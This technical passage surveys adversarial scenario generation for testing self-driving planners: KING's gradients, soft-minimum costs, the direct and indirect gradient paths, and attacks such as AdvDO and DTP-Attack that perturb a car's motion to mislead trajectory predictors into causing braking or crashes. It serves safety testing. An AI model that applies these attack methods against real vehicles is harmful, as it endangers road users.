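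A soft minimum lies between the two. For distances d₁ to d_T and a temperature ℓ, it is

−ℓ ln Σₜ exp(−dₜ/ℓ),

and the share of the gradient that goes to step t is exp(−dₜ/ℓ) divided by the sum of these terms. With ℓ = 1 m the soft minimum over time is 3.96 for A and 5.39 for B. It is lower than the true minimum because every additional close step reduces it, which is why B's five equal distances give less than 7.

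| Cost | Agent A | Agent B | Where the gradient goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over time, lowest agent | 8.8 | 7.0 | B, 20% at each step |
| Closest approach, lowest agent | 4.0 | 7.0 | A, all at step 3 |
| Soft minimum over time, lowest agent | 3.96 | 5.39 | A, 96% at step 3, nearly 2% each at steps 2 and 4 |
| Soft minimum over time and agents | 3.75 together | 3.75 together | A 81%, B 19% |

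As the temperature falls toward zero, the soft minimum approaches the distance at closest approach. As the temperature rises, the gradient spreads out until every step has an equal share, as in an average. Dividing the sum inside the logarithm by the number of steps makes these two limits exactly the minimum and the average, and the choice in this example then flips from A to B at a temperature of about 2.4 m.

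If the closest approach is at step 3, a cost based on it changes only A's controls before that step. An average over all steps also pulls the cars together after they have passed each other, when getting closer no longer helps. But it gives every control a gradient from the start, and it doesn't depend on a single moment that may shift between iterations. In one scenario that Yin and colleagues examined, an agent was about to turn right, and the average pulled it back toward the ego vehicle. They also found that hard selection of a single agent can fix the search on a poor candidate.

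Rempe and colleagues compute soft-minimum weights over all agents and all steps together, so STRIVE needs no adversary chosen in advance. It minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances between centers. With the numbers above, A's closest step gets a weight of 78% and each of B's steps gets about 4%. Most of the weight goes to the most likely attacker, but the others still receive some gradient.

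If the program treats the weights as constants, this works as intended and agent B is weakly attracted. If the gradient also runs through the weights, B is pushed away in this example, because as B moves further off, the drop in its weight lowers the cost by more than the increase in its squared distance raises it. A plain soft minimum of the distances avoids this problem because all of its slopes are positive.

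STRIVE also uses the weights to set how strongly it penalizes each agent for behavior that is unlikely under the learned traffic model. It multiplies each agent's penalty by 1 minus the agent's total weight, which gives a factor of 0.19 for A and 0.81 for B. Rempe and colleagues found that agents could hardly collide with the planner when this penalty was large, because the traffic model was trained on recordings without collisions. The factor relaxes the penalty for the car that has to drive unusually, while the others keep driving normally.

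### Aiming at a path and a time

The newest of these gradient methods, by Seyam and colleagues, splits the attraction into two terms. One draws the adversary toward the path that a differentiable stand-in for the planner predicts for the ego vehicle. The other pushes the two vehicles to reach the meeting point at the same time. Without the timing term, an adversary that crossed the path three seconds after the ego vehicle had passed would get the lowest possible cost.

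KING's distance compares positions at the same time step, so it combines place and time, but sometimes in an unhelpful way. Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s on roads that cross at right angles, and the adversary reaches the crossing one second after the ego vehicle. Their centers are closest, about 7 m apart, when the ego vehicle is 5 m past the crossing and the adversary is 5 m short of it. The ego vehicle is then at 45 degrees to the adversary's direction of travel, so the gradient pushes the adversary to turn as much as to speed up. Turning would leave it following an ego vehicle it can't catch. The adversary's path is already right, and a separate timing term would push it only to arrive earlier.

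Other terms in this cost keep the adversary on the drivable area, clear of other agents, and within realistic limits on steering, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). KING's cost has no jerk term, so it doesn't discourage an agent from accelerating fully in one step and braking hard in the next. Seyam and colleagues optimize the controls with 40 steps of Adam for each attack. They give no formulas or weights for the terms and report no ablation like KING's, so it is hard to know how much each term contributes.

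Every penalty adds a weight that someone has to tune. *CCFM* (2026) avoids some of this tuning by making the collision a hard constraint. A rule picks the most threatening collision type that is physically possible and the vehicle that will cause it, called the adversary. A generative traffic model then produces the motion of all the vehicles, and a numerical solver adjusts the adversary's motion until it satisfies the constraints for that collision type. The other vehicles have no constraints and react to traffic.

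### Smoothing by random perturbation

Another way to get a gradient from a yes-or-no collision test is to add random noise to the controls and optimize the average result. Suppose an agent passes 0.5 m from the ego vehicle, and the noise shifts its path sideways in each run by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. About 16% of the runs end in a crash. If the original path were 10 cm closer, about 21% would. The crash probability changes smoothly with the path, even though each run either crashes or doesn't.

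The difficulty lies in estimating this slope. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compare two estimates for a cost f and noise w with standard deviation σ. The first-order estimate averages the exact derivatives of the individual runs. The zeroth-order estimate uses only the costs, averaging

(f(θ + w) − f(θ)) · w / σ²

over the runs. For the crash test, the derivative in each run is zero, so the first-order estimate is zero too, although the true slope is about 0.48 per meter. More runs don't help. The estimate also looks perfectly reliable, because all the runs agree.

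The zeroth-order estimate is correct on average but noisy. In this example, it would take about 600 runs to bring its standard error down to 10% of the slope for a single direction of movement. At KING's 1.5 seconds per run, this would take 15 minutes. At Waymax's half a millisecond per step, 600 runs of 80 steps would take about 24 seconds plus the planner's computing time. Suh and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the variance that grows with the number of time steps times the number of controls per step, a product that reaches 640 in KING's largest setting.

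Replacing the jump with a steep ramp doesn't solve the problem either. If the crash test rises from 0 to 1 over the last centimeter, only about one run in 200 lands on the ramp, where the derivative is 100 per meter. The estimate is now correct when averaged over enough runs, but with 100 runs there is a 62% chance that none lands on the ramp and the estimate is again exactly zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. They show it in simulated friction and propose mixing the two estimates, with more weight on the zeroth-order one when the two differ too much.

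In their experiment where one block pushes another toward a target, the first-order estimate did better than the zeroth-order estimate when a soft spring modeled the contact, but worse when the spring was 100 times as stiff. In a tennis-like game, a controller trained with first-order gradients still missed many balls, because a small change in the paddle's position can turn a hit into a miss.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* They confirmed that jumps can ruin first-order estimates, but found that the mixture proposed by Suh and colleagues needed a different setting for each task, ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. Their version switches to the zeroth-order estimate when a statistical test detects signs of a jump, and it worked with the same setting on every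 task. They had expected the stiff spring to cause bias as well, but found that the problem there was variance.

Onoda and colleagues then tested three standard control tasks, in which a controller balances a pole or makes a simulated robot walk or hop. They stiffened the contacts by a factor of 10 for the walker and 50 for the hopper. A simpler method did best on the two robots. It weights the first-order and zeroth-order gradient estimates by how much each varies across parallel runs, separately for every time step and control, and doesn't look for jumps. On the hopping task, first-order gradients alone did worse than zeroth-order ones, but the weighted mixture did better than either. The mixture with a check for bias did no better than ordinary weighting by variance, even after tuning. They conclude that variance is often a bigger problem than bias in such tasks.

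It is unclear how much of this carries over to traffic. KING computes one exact gradient from one noise-free rollout, so it has no spread across runs to measure. A distance cost also avoids the main failure, since it changes continuously and its derivative is informative from far away. Random shifts of half a meter would not help an agent 12 m from the ego vehicle, because almost none of the runs would crash. The road term is a form of smoothing, though. Blurring the off-road map with a Gaussian gives exactly the average of the yes-or-no road test over random shifts of the car's corner. KING calculates this average directly, so it has no sampling noise.

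### The jumps and kinks that remain

Contact causes much of the trouble in the robotics experiments, but that difficulty is mostly absent here. Hanselmann and colleagues end the rollout when the ego vehicle's bounding box touches another, so the simulation never has to model crumpling metal, friction between two bodies or the path of a car after the impact.

The remaining problems in the cost itself are mostly kinks, where the value is continuous but the slope changes abruptly. The repulsion term has one at 1.25 m, where it switches on. Hard limits on steering, acceleration and speed also produce kinks, with no gradient beyond the limit. The most disruptive kink is the switch between agents. If B's average distance in the example above rose past 8.8 m, the whole attraction would move from B's controls to A's in one iteration. Adam follows a running average of past gradients, so it would keep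 changing B's controls for a while. With KING's setting for that average, these further changes would add up to about four more full updates, and the changes already made to B's path would stay.

The planner can make the collision cost discontinuous. The rule-based driver that Hanselmann and colleagues use to produce their starting traffic predicts where the other cars will be over the next second, or the next four at a junction, and sets its target speed to zero if any of the predicted boxes overlaps its own. If a driver like this controlled the ego vehicle, a one-centimeter change in an agent's position could decide whether it brakes. A car moving at 4 m/s stops after 1.3 m if it brakes at 6 m/s², but travels 8 m in two seconds if it doesn't brake.

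KING's ego vehicle has softer controls, but the algorithm as printed by Hanselmann and colleagues still contains one jump. When the planner requests a speed below 0.6 m/s, the controller switches to a different braking formula. For a car traveling at 4 m/s, the weight on braking drops at that point from nearly 1 to 0.5, so the car suddenly brakes about half as hard. It returns to nearly full braking only as the requested speed falls further. The released code may differ. Such a jump changes the ego vehicle's path, and therefore the collision cost, whichever gradient the search uses. A gradient that runs only through the agents' motion model omits the ego vehicle's reaction altogether, while one that also runs through the planner includes the slope on either side of the jump but not the jump itself.

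## How much of the simulation loop to differentiate

An adversarial agent's steering affects the collision cost in two ways. It moves the agent, which changes the distance to the ego vehicle. It also changes what the planner sees, so the ego vehicle may brake or swerve, which changes the distance again. A search can backpropagate through both effects or only through the agent's own motion. This choice determines which planners the search can attack and how long each update takes, and it can change the sign of the gradient.

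### The direct path and the indirect path

Write sₜ for the state of an adversarial agent at step t, uₜ for its controls, eₜ for the state of the ego vehicle and κ for the motion model. One step of a closed-loop rollout is then

sₜ₊₁ = κ(sₜ, uₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = κ(eₜ, g(eₜ, sₜ))

The function g covers everything between the traffic and the ego vehicle's commands: the renderer that draws the planner's input, the planner, and the controllers that turn its output into steering and throttle. The slope of the cost with respect to the controls at step k has two parts:

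dC/duₖ = Σₜ ∂C/∂sₜ · dsₜ/duₖ + Σₜ ∂C/∂eₜ · deₜ/duₖ

The first sum is the direct path, and its factor dsₜ/duₖ is the chain of derivatives through the bicycle model. The second sum is the indirect path. Its factor deₜ/duₖ starts at zero and then follows

deₜ₊₁/duₖ = (A + B · ∂g/∂e) · deₜ/duₖ + B · ∂g/∂s · dsₜ/duₖ

where A and B are the derivatives of κ with respect to the ego vehicle's state and commands. The last term brings in the planner's reaction to the agent's new position. The bracket carries the result forward, including the planner's reaction to its own changed position.

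KING (Hanselmann et al.) uses only the direct path. It treats the planner's commands as constants in the backward pass, which sets both derivatives of g to zero, so deₜ/duₖ stays zero throughout. The result is the gradient for an ego vehicle that replays its path from the latest rollout. The rollout is still closed loop, since the planner drives again after each update and reacts to the new traffic, but the gradient omits that reaction.

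The derivative ∂g/∂s is a product of derivatives through the renderer, the planner and the controllers, so one missing or zero factor blocks the gradient. AIM-BEV's input is an image with five pixels per meter. If a drawing routine only fills or empties each pixel, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, like that of a yes-or-no collision test. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore render the image with a differentiable rasterizer, whose pixel values change gradually as a car's edge moves across them.

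| Search | Planner and controllers | Renderer | Motion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-free | Run only | Run only | Run only |
| Direct path | Run only | Run only | Differentiable for the agents; a proxy is enough |
| Direct and indirect path | Differentiable | Differentiable | Differentiable for the agents and the ego vehicle |

Gradient attacks on neural networks usually need white-box access to the network's weights and gradients, but the direct path doesn't, because its gradient comes from the motion model. The planner could therefore run on another company's server, as long as it returned commands at every step.

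The direct gradient sometimes equals the full gradient. For example, AIM-BEV's input covers the road ahead of the ego vehicle and to each side but not behind, so an agent that stays behind the ego vehicle has no effect on the planner.

### What the direct path leaves out

Suppose the ego vehicle follows an adversarial lead car on a straight road, and each time step lasts 1 s. The ego vehicle accelerates by 0.25 m/s² for each meter the gap exceeds its target, and brakes by the same amount for each meter the gap falls short. If the lead car accelerates by an extra 1 m/s² in the first step only, it is 1 m/s faster from then on and moves an extra meter per step. The direct path includes only this effect, while the full simulation also includes the ego vehicle speeding up in response to the larger gap.

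The table gives the change in the gap per m/s² of extra acceleration in the first step. The last column is for a better driver, who also accelerates by 1 m/s² for each 1 m/s that the lead car is faster.

| After step | Direct path | Full derivative, ego reacts to the gap | Full derivative, ego reacts to gap and speed difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
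| 6 | 5 | 2.56 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 7 | −0.45 | 0.11 |

With the driver who watches only the gap, the slope's sign has flipped by step 8. The lead car is 7 m further along than it would have been, but the ego vehicle has gained 7.45 m and is still closing in. To cause a collision at step 8, the search should therefore make the lead car speed up at first, so that the ego vehicle goes too fast, and brake later. Following only the direct path's gradient would make the lead car brake from the start. Rerunning the simulation doesn't correct this, because the direct slope is 7 whatever the ego vehicle does.

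The direct path is more accurate for the other commands. For the gap after eight steps, the full derivatives with respect to the eight accelerations are −0.45, 1.38, 2.56, 3.00, 2.75, 2.00, 1.00 and 0, while the direct path gives 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Only the first has the wrong sign, and the last three agree exactly because the ego vehicle has no time to respond before step 8. If the search lowers all eight accelerations by 0.1 m/s², the gap shrinks by 1.22 m, compared with the 2.8 m estimated from the direct path. Raising the first acceleration and lowering the rest would shrink the gap by only slightly more, 1.31 m. So a gradient can be badly wrong in size and still lead to a useful update.

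Hanselmann and colleagues suggest that the indirect path becomes more important as planners become more robust to attacks, and the example supports this. If the ego vehicle ignores the lead car, the direct path is exact. Against the better driver, its slopes all have the right sign, but lowering every acceleration by 0.1 m/s² now closes the gap by only 0.39 m. The direct path also puts the most weight on the earliest commands, which this driver has the most time to counter. Its slope for the first command is seven times the slope for the seventh, while the true slope is about a ninth as large.

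AIM-BEV is probably closer to the driver who watches only the gap, because its input image shows the other cars' positions at one moment but not their speeds. However, it learned to drive from ordinary traffic, so it may hardly react to unusual maneuvers.

### Exploding gradients

Each backward step adds to the gradient on the direct path, but on the indirect path it multiplies the gradient by the bracket A + B · ∂g/∂e, so the effect can compound. For the driver who watches only the gap, the swings in the derivative grow by about 12% per step. After 80 steps, the full derivative with respect to the first acceleration would be about −12,000 m per m/s², compared with 79 on the direct path. A 1 m/s² change would not move a real car 12,000 m, and the derivative is accurate only for tiny changes.

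The growth depends on the length of the time step and how strongly the planner reacts. With KING's quarter-second steps, the same driver's swings would grow by a factor of only 1.9 over 80 steps. For a driver ten times as sensitive, the factor would be about 330. A neural network can react very sharply when it is close to switching between braking and driving on.

Hanselmann and colleagues saw exploding gradients along the indirect path, so they clipped the gradient that passes through the bird's-eye-view image to a maximum norm of 0.05, which shortens it without changing its direction. This makes the search usable, but when clipping takes effect, the total gradient is no longer the exact derivative, because the indirect path counts for less relative to the agents' own motion.

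The indirect path is also why AIM-BEV's controllers use soft limits. For example, one tanh function keeps the steering command between −1 and 1, and another caps the throttle at 0.75. The controllers also calculate their corrections from the last four steps, which adds more links between time steps.

The planner network may itself produce misleading gradients. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes this problem in a learned model of how the world responds to actions. When the optimizer could also adjust the model's input states, it exploited the model's erratic response to small input changes, much as tiny pixel changes can fool an image classifier. The remedy was to block the gradient through the state inputs and keep the gradient for the actions. KING does something similar.

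The comparison with KING has a limit. A plan that exploits errors in a learned world model fails in the real world, where those errors don't exist. But a planner's strange reaction to a small shift in a car's position is a real property of the system under test, and a developer may want to know about it. Sharp, irregular gradients still make the search harder, because each one is accurate only over a very small distance.

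Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, cut even more of the chain. They train a driving network in Waymax to follow recorded drives. Because a long product of such derivatives can vanish or explode, they backpropagate from each new position only through one step of the motion model to the action that caused it. The gradient doesn't continue into the earlier simulator state or through the network's observation, although it does reach earlier steps through the network's memory. Their network hit another road user in 8.0% of test scenes, compared with 24.8% for a network that learned to copy recorded actions, but it was further from the recorded path on average (2.0 m against 1.4 m).

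Nachkov and colleagues can cut the gradients between steps because they have a recorded target position for every step, so they can train each action on its immediate result. A collision gives no such target for the earlier steps, so an adversarial search needs the full chain of gradients through the agent's own motion.

### KING against gradient-free search

Hanselmann and colleagues tested whether the direct path is good enough by comparing KING with five methods that don't backpropagate. Each method attacked AIM-BEV with one, two or four adversarial agents on 80 routes through junctions, 20 in each of four CARLA towns. Rollouts were KING's usual 20 seconds at four steps per second. Each method had 180 seconds per route on one graphics card, and only valid collisions counted.

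Random search and SimBA try random changes to the controls, but SimBA keeps each change that helps. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm, and Bandit-TD estimates a gradient by comparing runs. Bayesian optimization, the fifth method, did best in AdvSim's comparison. Hanselmann and colleagues gave Bandit-TD the optimizer settings they chose for KING and tuned the other four methods separately for each number of agents. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

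| Method | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | Overall | Seconds per iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KING, direct path | 86.25 | 82.50 | 78.75 | 82.50 | 1.90 |
| KING, both paths | 78.75 | 72.50 | 76.25 | 75.83 | 3.27 |
| CMA-ES | 67.50 | 75.00 | 62.50 | 68.33 | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.50 | 68.75 | 68.75 | 66.67 | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimization | 63.75 | 68.75 | 63.75 | 65.00 | 1.73 |
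| SimBA | 60.00 | 71.25 | 61.25 | 64.17 | 1.38 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.50 | 30.00 | 21.25 | 29.58 | 4.43 |

KING's abstract reports a success rate 20% higher than gradient-free search, in relative terms. KING succeeded in 198 of the 240 attacks and CMA-ES in 164, a difference of 14 percentage points. That is still too large to be chance, and KING used about 95 iterations per route, compared with 129 for CMA-ES.

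KING's success rate was 19 points higher than the best gradient-free method's with one agent, 8 with two and 10 with four, although one would expect gradients to help most when there are many controls to adjust. KING's success rate fell as agents were added, while the gradient-free methods often did best with two. Hanselmann and colleagues explain that a second agent makes it easier to find one that can hit the ego vehicle, but with four it becomes harder to keep them all on the road and away from each other.

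More controls did affect the time each method took to find collisions in half of the scenarios, given here in seconds.

| Method | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KING, direct path | 9.98 | 6.96 | 6.40 | 7.78 |
| KING, both paths | 19.33 | 14.68 | 14.67 | 16.14 |
| CMA-ES | 9.34 | 6.73 | 9.39 | 8.17 |
| Random search | 9.25 | 7.38 | 15.22 | 9.66 |
| Bayesian optimization | 11.88 | 10.01 | 22.12 | 14.34 |
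| SimBA | 14.14 | 14.35 | 19.68 | 15.84 |

With one or two agents, CMA-ES reached a 50% collision rate slightly faster than KING. With four, KING took about two-thirds as long as CMA-ES and less than half as long as random search. Bandit-TD never reached a 50% collision rate.

Dividing each of these times by the seconds per iteration gives only 3 to 13 iterations, even for random search, so about half of the starting scenarios must have been easy to turn into crashes.

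A cruder test in the supplement supports the same conclusion. Hanselmann and colleagues took the agent that came closest to a collision, randomly shifted it by up to 2 m and 15 degrees one or two seconds earlier, and let the simulation continue for two seconds. With four agents, this found collisions in up to 61.25% of scenarios. The version with the larger shift, applied two seconds earlier, reached half of them in 7.84 seconds, nearly as fast as KING. KING's advantage is therefore in the harder scenarios, where random changes rarely work.

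Bandit-TD's poor result agrees with AdvSim's, where gradients estimated from whole runs also did worse than the other searches. Bandit-TD did poorly partly because its iterations are slow, so only about 41 fit into the time limit. With a larger budget, it partially caught up with the other gradient-free methods.

### Does the indirect path help?

KING with both paths did better than every gradient-free method but worse than KING with the direct path alone. The two KING variants differ by 16 successful attacks out of 240, and only 2 of those 16 come from the 80 attacks with four agents. Each route appears three times, once for each number of agents, so the 240 attacks aren't independent. The two variants therefore seem roughly equal in success, but the direct path is clearly faster.

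Running the simulation takes about 1.4 seconds per iteration, judging by random search, which computes no gradients. Backpropagating through the agents' motion and the cost (the direct path) adds about 0.5 seconds. Backpropagating through the planner and the renderer as well adds another 1.4 seconds. Three minutes is therefore enough for about 95 updates with the direct path alone, or about 55 with both paths.

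In a preliminary experiment with a looser time limit, Hanselmann and colleagues also compared the variants at equal numbers of iterations and found similar results. So the derivative of this planner's reaction brought no visible benefit, even when the extra computing time didn't count. One possible explanation is that AIM-BEV reacts too little for the indirect path to matter, which fits their hypothesis about robust planners. Another is that the clipping removed most of the indirect path's contribution. A comparison on a planner that reacts well would help to separate these explanations, but Hanselmann and colleagues didn't report one.

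Yin and colleagues take the opposite approach in ReGentS. They say Waymax lets them efficiently compute the exact gradient over the whole rollout, which they present as an advantage over KING's approximation. Their planner is an adapted AIM-BEV, which they trained in PyTorch and converted for use in JAX.

It is hard to tell how much this exactness matters, because ReGentS also has new rules for choosing and steering adversaries, so its results against KING don't isolate the effect of the gradient. ReGentS also doesn't explain how its rasterizer handles vehicle edges. If the rasterizer fills pixels with a yes-or-no test, JAX will return a zero derivative for the image without warning, and the "exact" gradient will contain little or nothing of the planner's reaction to other cars. A finite-difference check on the ego vehicle's path would show whether this happens.

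Even the direct path needs care in Waymax. Nachkov and colleagues added a tiny constant inside a square root in the bicycle model because the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. They also replaced the modulo operation that keeps headings within one full turn, since it made the derivatives discontinuous. Other derivatives can be computed but are useless. For example, the derivative of a car's future position with respect to a traffic light is always zero because the motion model doesn't depend on the light.

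### Planners whose input has no gradients

The main practical reason to use the direct path is that it works when the indirect path doesn't exist. Hanselmann and colleagues showed this with the released version of TransFuser, which takes its camera images and laser scans from CARLA's non-differentiable graphics engine.

With four agents, KING made TransFuser crash in at least 80% of the scenarios. TransFuser collided on 17.48% of 82 junction routes with dense traffic and CARLA's hand-written scenarios, but those routes were different, and a search that keeps trying until it causes a crash will find more crashes than a fixed test. In one KING example, an agent stopped in the middle of a junction and TransFuser failed to brake for it. In others, TransFuser had trouble with merging traffic.

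Hanselmann and colleagues did not run the gradient-free methods on TransFuser, so the experiment shows that the direct path works on such a planner but not that it outperforms random search.

TransFuser and AIM-BEV failed in similar ways, although TransFuser reads sensor data and AIM-BEV reads a clean top-down picture. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary CARLA traffic on which both were trained. This is plausible, but the search method may also contribute. The direct gradient doesn't account for how either planner would react, so if two planners drive along the same path, it pushes the agents in the same direction for both.

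Gradient-free methods can also reward outcomes that have no derivative. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a generative model that decides where one car starts and where it is heading. Ordinary driving software then controls every vehicle. The reward is highest when the moving ego vehicle hits something with its front, a yes-or-no condition that would give KING no gradient. Across 12 combinations of planners and traffic behavior, the share of scenes with such a collision rose from 0.15% with recorded starting positions to 0.97% with the trained model. These rates are far lower than KING's because no car tries to cause a crash after the start.

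The direct path requires running the planner in every iteration, which can take a lot of compute if the planner's input is realistic video. The renderer that Seyam and colleagues use needs about 1.4 GPU-hours for a 5.4-second clip from six cameras. An attack with 40 updates would take 56 GPU-hours for rendering alone, so Seyam and colleagues attack a differentiable surrogate planner that doesn't need images.

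## Attacks on planners that read trajectories or camera images

KING's direct gradient can only pull an adversarial agent toward the ego vehicle, because it leaves out the planner's reaction. An agent can also cause a crash without driving at anyone, if its movement makes the ego vehicle's software forecast wrongly and the ego vehicle brakes or swerves into a collision. Finding such crashes by gradient descent requires backpropagating through the learned model that makes the forecast. Planners that read camera images are harder to attack this way, because the gradient would also have to pass through a video renderer.

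### How an agent's past motion misleads a planner

Many self-driving systems contain a trajectory predictor, a neural network that forecasts the next few seconds of every nearby road user's movement from the last few. The planner chooses a path that avoids the forecast positions. A planner whose input includes the past or predicted trajectories of other vehicles is called trajectory-conditioned.

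Suppose a car driving parallel to the ego vehicle in the next lane drifts 20 cm toward it over half a second, a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s. A predictor that extended this motion for six seconds would move the car 2.4 m sideways. In lanes 3.7 m wide, that is far enough to hit the ego vehicle, so the planner brakes. The other car then drifts back, having never left its lane.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) made a predictor forecast a false lane change by altering three seconds of a neighboring car's path by at most 0.5 m. The predictor's average error toward the ego vehicle's side rose from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, and the forecast path crossed the ego vehicle's. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the ego vehicle would brake at 12 m/s², slightly more than ordinary tires allow, and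 could be hit from behind. They also reproduced the attack on Apollo itself in a simulator.

Let u be the agent's controls over the recent past, X the path they produce, Ŷ the predictor's forecast and l the forecast error. The gradient is

dl/du = ∂l/∂Ŷ · ∂Ŷ/∂X · ∂X/∂u

The last factor comes from the bicycle model, as in KING. The middle factor is the predictor's derivative, so the search needs white-box access to the predictor's weights. The planner doesn't appear in the product. The search maximizes the forecast error, and whether this causes a crash depends on how the planner uses the forecast.

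### How AdvDO builds an attack

AdvDO, by Cao and colleagues, starts from a recorded car and the controls that reproduce its path. It then changes those controls to minimize

L = −l_obj + α l_col + β l_bh + γ l_dyn

The first term, l_obj, is the average distance between the forecast and the car's recorded future. Cao and colleagues write it with a plus sign, but they want to increase the error, so it needs a minus sign if the sum is minimized.

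The collision term l_col averages 1 / (distance + 1) over the other vehicles. This fraction is 0.5 for a vehicle 1 m away and 0.1 for one 9 m away, so minimizing l_col pushes the agent away from them. KING's attraction term instead pulls vehicles together.

The closeness term l_bh keeps the car near its recorded path. For a deviation of d meters and a tolerance ε of 1 m, about half a lane, it is

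d/ε − sigmoid(d/ε) + 0.5

This term is 0 on the recorded path, 0.77 at 1 m and 1.62 at 2 m. With the published weight β = 0.1, a deviation of 1 m adds only 0.08 to the cost, which an 8 cm larger forecast error offsets. As printed, the term discourages large deviations but doesn't forbid them. The last term, l_dyn, penalizes physically implausible motion.

The search uses 30 steps of projected gradient descent, which is gradient descent with a correction after every step. In each step, the bicycle model turns the controls into a path, the predictor makes its forecast, and backpropagation computes the gradients. The program then updates the controls and clips every acceleration and curvature to its physical limits. Clipping is simple because the bicycle model turns any permitted controls into a path that obeys those limits. Clipping positions would be harder, since moving one position changes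 the speeds before and after it.

Cao and colleagues tested two versions. One fixes the car's state at the start of the recorded history and lets everything after that change. The other fixes the car's state at the moment of the forecast.

A planner usually replans every fraction of a second, so a single bad forecast may do little harm. For their closed-loop test, the researchers therefore optimized one path to mislead six consecutive forecasts, half a second apart, by adding up the losses. This is harder than misleading one forecast. Each forecast uses four past positions and shares some of these positions with its neighbors, so moving one position to worsen one forecast also affects others. When Zhang and colleagues tested their own attack on Apolloscape, a set of urban driving recordings, the average sideways deviation was 2.49 m for a single forecast and 0.95 m for three seconds of consecutive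 forecasts.

### What AdvDO achieved

Cao and colleagues attacked two predictors on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. Both predictors used two seconds of history to forecast the next six seconds. AgentFormer uses a transformer that lets any agent's state at one time directly influence any other agent's state at another time. Trajectron++ processes time and interactions in separate networks. The table gives the average forecast error in meters. The planning-aware error weights each forecast by how strongly the ego vehicle's planning cost depends on it.

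| Predictor | No attack | Attack, current state fixed | Attack, starting state fixed | Planning-aware error, no attack | Planning-aware error, starting state fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.23 | 3.39 | 1.38 | 2.05 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 | 1.46 | 2.24 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.48 | 3.20 | 1.42 | 2.11 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.49 | 3.58 | 1.76 | 2.46 |

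The paper's abstract reports increases of more than 50% in prediction error and 37% in planning-aware error. The averages in the table rose by more, with increases of 70% to 85% in prediction error and 40% to 53% in planning-aware error.

Fixing the current state removes more than half of the effect for every predictor, and nearly four-fifths for AgentFormer without a map. Part of the larger effect, measured when the current state can change, may not be the predictor's mistake. If the attack moves the car sideways or turns it before the forecast begins, even a perfect forecast from the new state would differ from the recorded future, and the metric would count the difference as error. Fixing the current state avoids this problem but leaves the search less freedom.

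The attack works mainly through the forecast for the adversarial agent. For the other agents, the attack raised the average forecast error only from 1.83 m to 2.03 m with AgentFormer and from 1.88 m to 1.98 m with Trajectron++.

To see whether bad forecasts cause crashes, Cao and colleagues connected the predictor to two planners. One follows fixed rules and keeps to the center of the lane. The other, based on model predictive control (MPC), samples possible paths and optimizes the vehicle's motion along them. The ego vehicle followed a single six-second plan in open loop and replanned every half second in closed loop.

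| Outcome under attack, out of 150 | Rule-based, open loop | Rule-based, closed loop | MPC, open loop | MPC, closed loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | 26 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Driving off the road | none | none | 43 | 23 |

The rule-based planner can't leave the road, but it also can't dodge oncoming cars, which explains its higher number of collisions. Replanning prevented about half of its collisions and a third of the MPC planner's.

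These counts don't show how many crashes the attack caused, because Cao and colleagues report no run of the same planners without an attack. In their closed-loop tests, only the ego vehicle reacts, while the other cars replay their recorded motion. In one example, a false forecast makes the ego vehicle stop and the car behind hits it. A real driver might have braked in time, but the replayed car couldn't react. Off-road driving is better evidence of the attack's effect because it doesn't depend on how other cars react.

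### Are gradients necessary?

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, classifies AdvDO as a white-box attack on trajectory planners, and AdvSim and STRIVE as black-box attacks. These labels describe the attacker's access to the system under test, so a black-box attack such as STRIVE can still use gradients.

Zhang and colleagues compared white-box and black-box versions of the same attack. The attack changes past positions instead of controls, moving each position by at most 1 m. If the altered path exceeds a limit on speed, acceleration or jerk, the program scales the whole change down until it fits. The white-box version takes up to 100 gradient steps. The black-box version uses particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly moves ten candidate changes toward the best ones found so far. It runs for up to 100 iterations, so it makes up to about 1,000 forecasts.

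On Apolloscape, the two versions increased the forecast error by very similar amounts, although the gradient version needed smaller changes to the path. Gradients were probably less of an advantage here because the search space is small enough for ten candidates to cover well. Six past positions with two coordinates each make 12 unknowns, while a single KING agent has 160.

Attackers without access to a model can also build an attack on a different model and apply it to the first. In tests on three predictors, Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of the altered paths also increased the error of a model they weren't made for, but the resulting errors were only 16% to 65% as large as on the original model.

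*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs even less feedback per query, only a yes or no on whether the forecast shifted by more than a threshold, such as 2 m sideways. The search starts from a randomly altered path that gets a yes. It then alternates between a random step that keeps roughly the same distance from the original path and a step toward the original. It accepts only steps that still get a yes, so it moves along the boundary between yes and no answers until the altered path is as close to the original as it can get. In one example, the average deviation fell from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 queries and to 0.29 m after 2,007.

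With a budget of 1,000 queries per scenario, the attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against predictors without a map and in 41% against Trajectron++ with a map. AdvDO reports a similar but smaller difference, with errors about 11% lower when the predictor had a map. The map can help because the adversarial agent can't change it.

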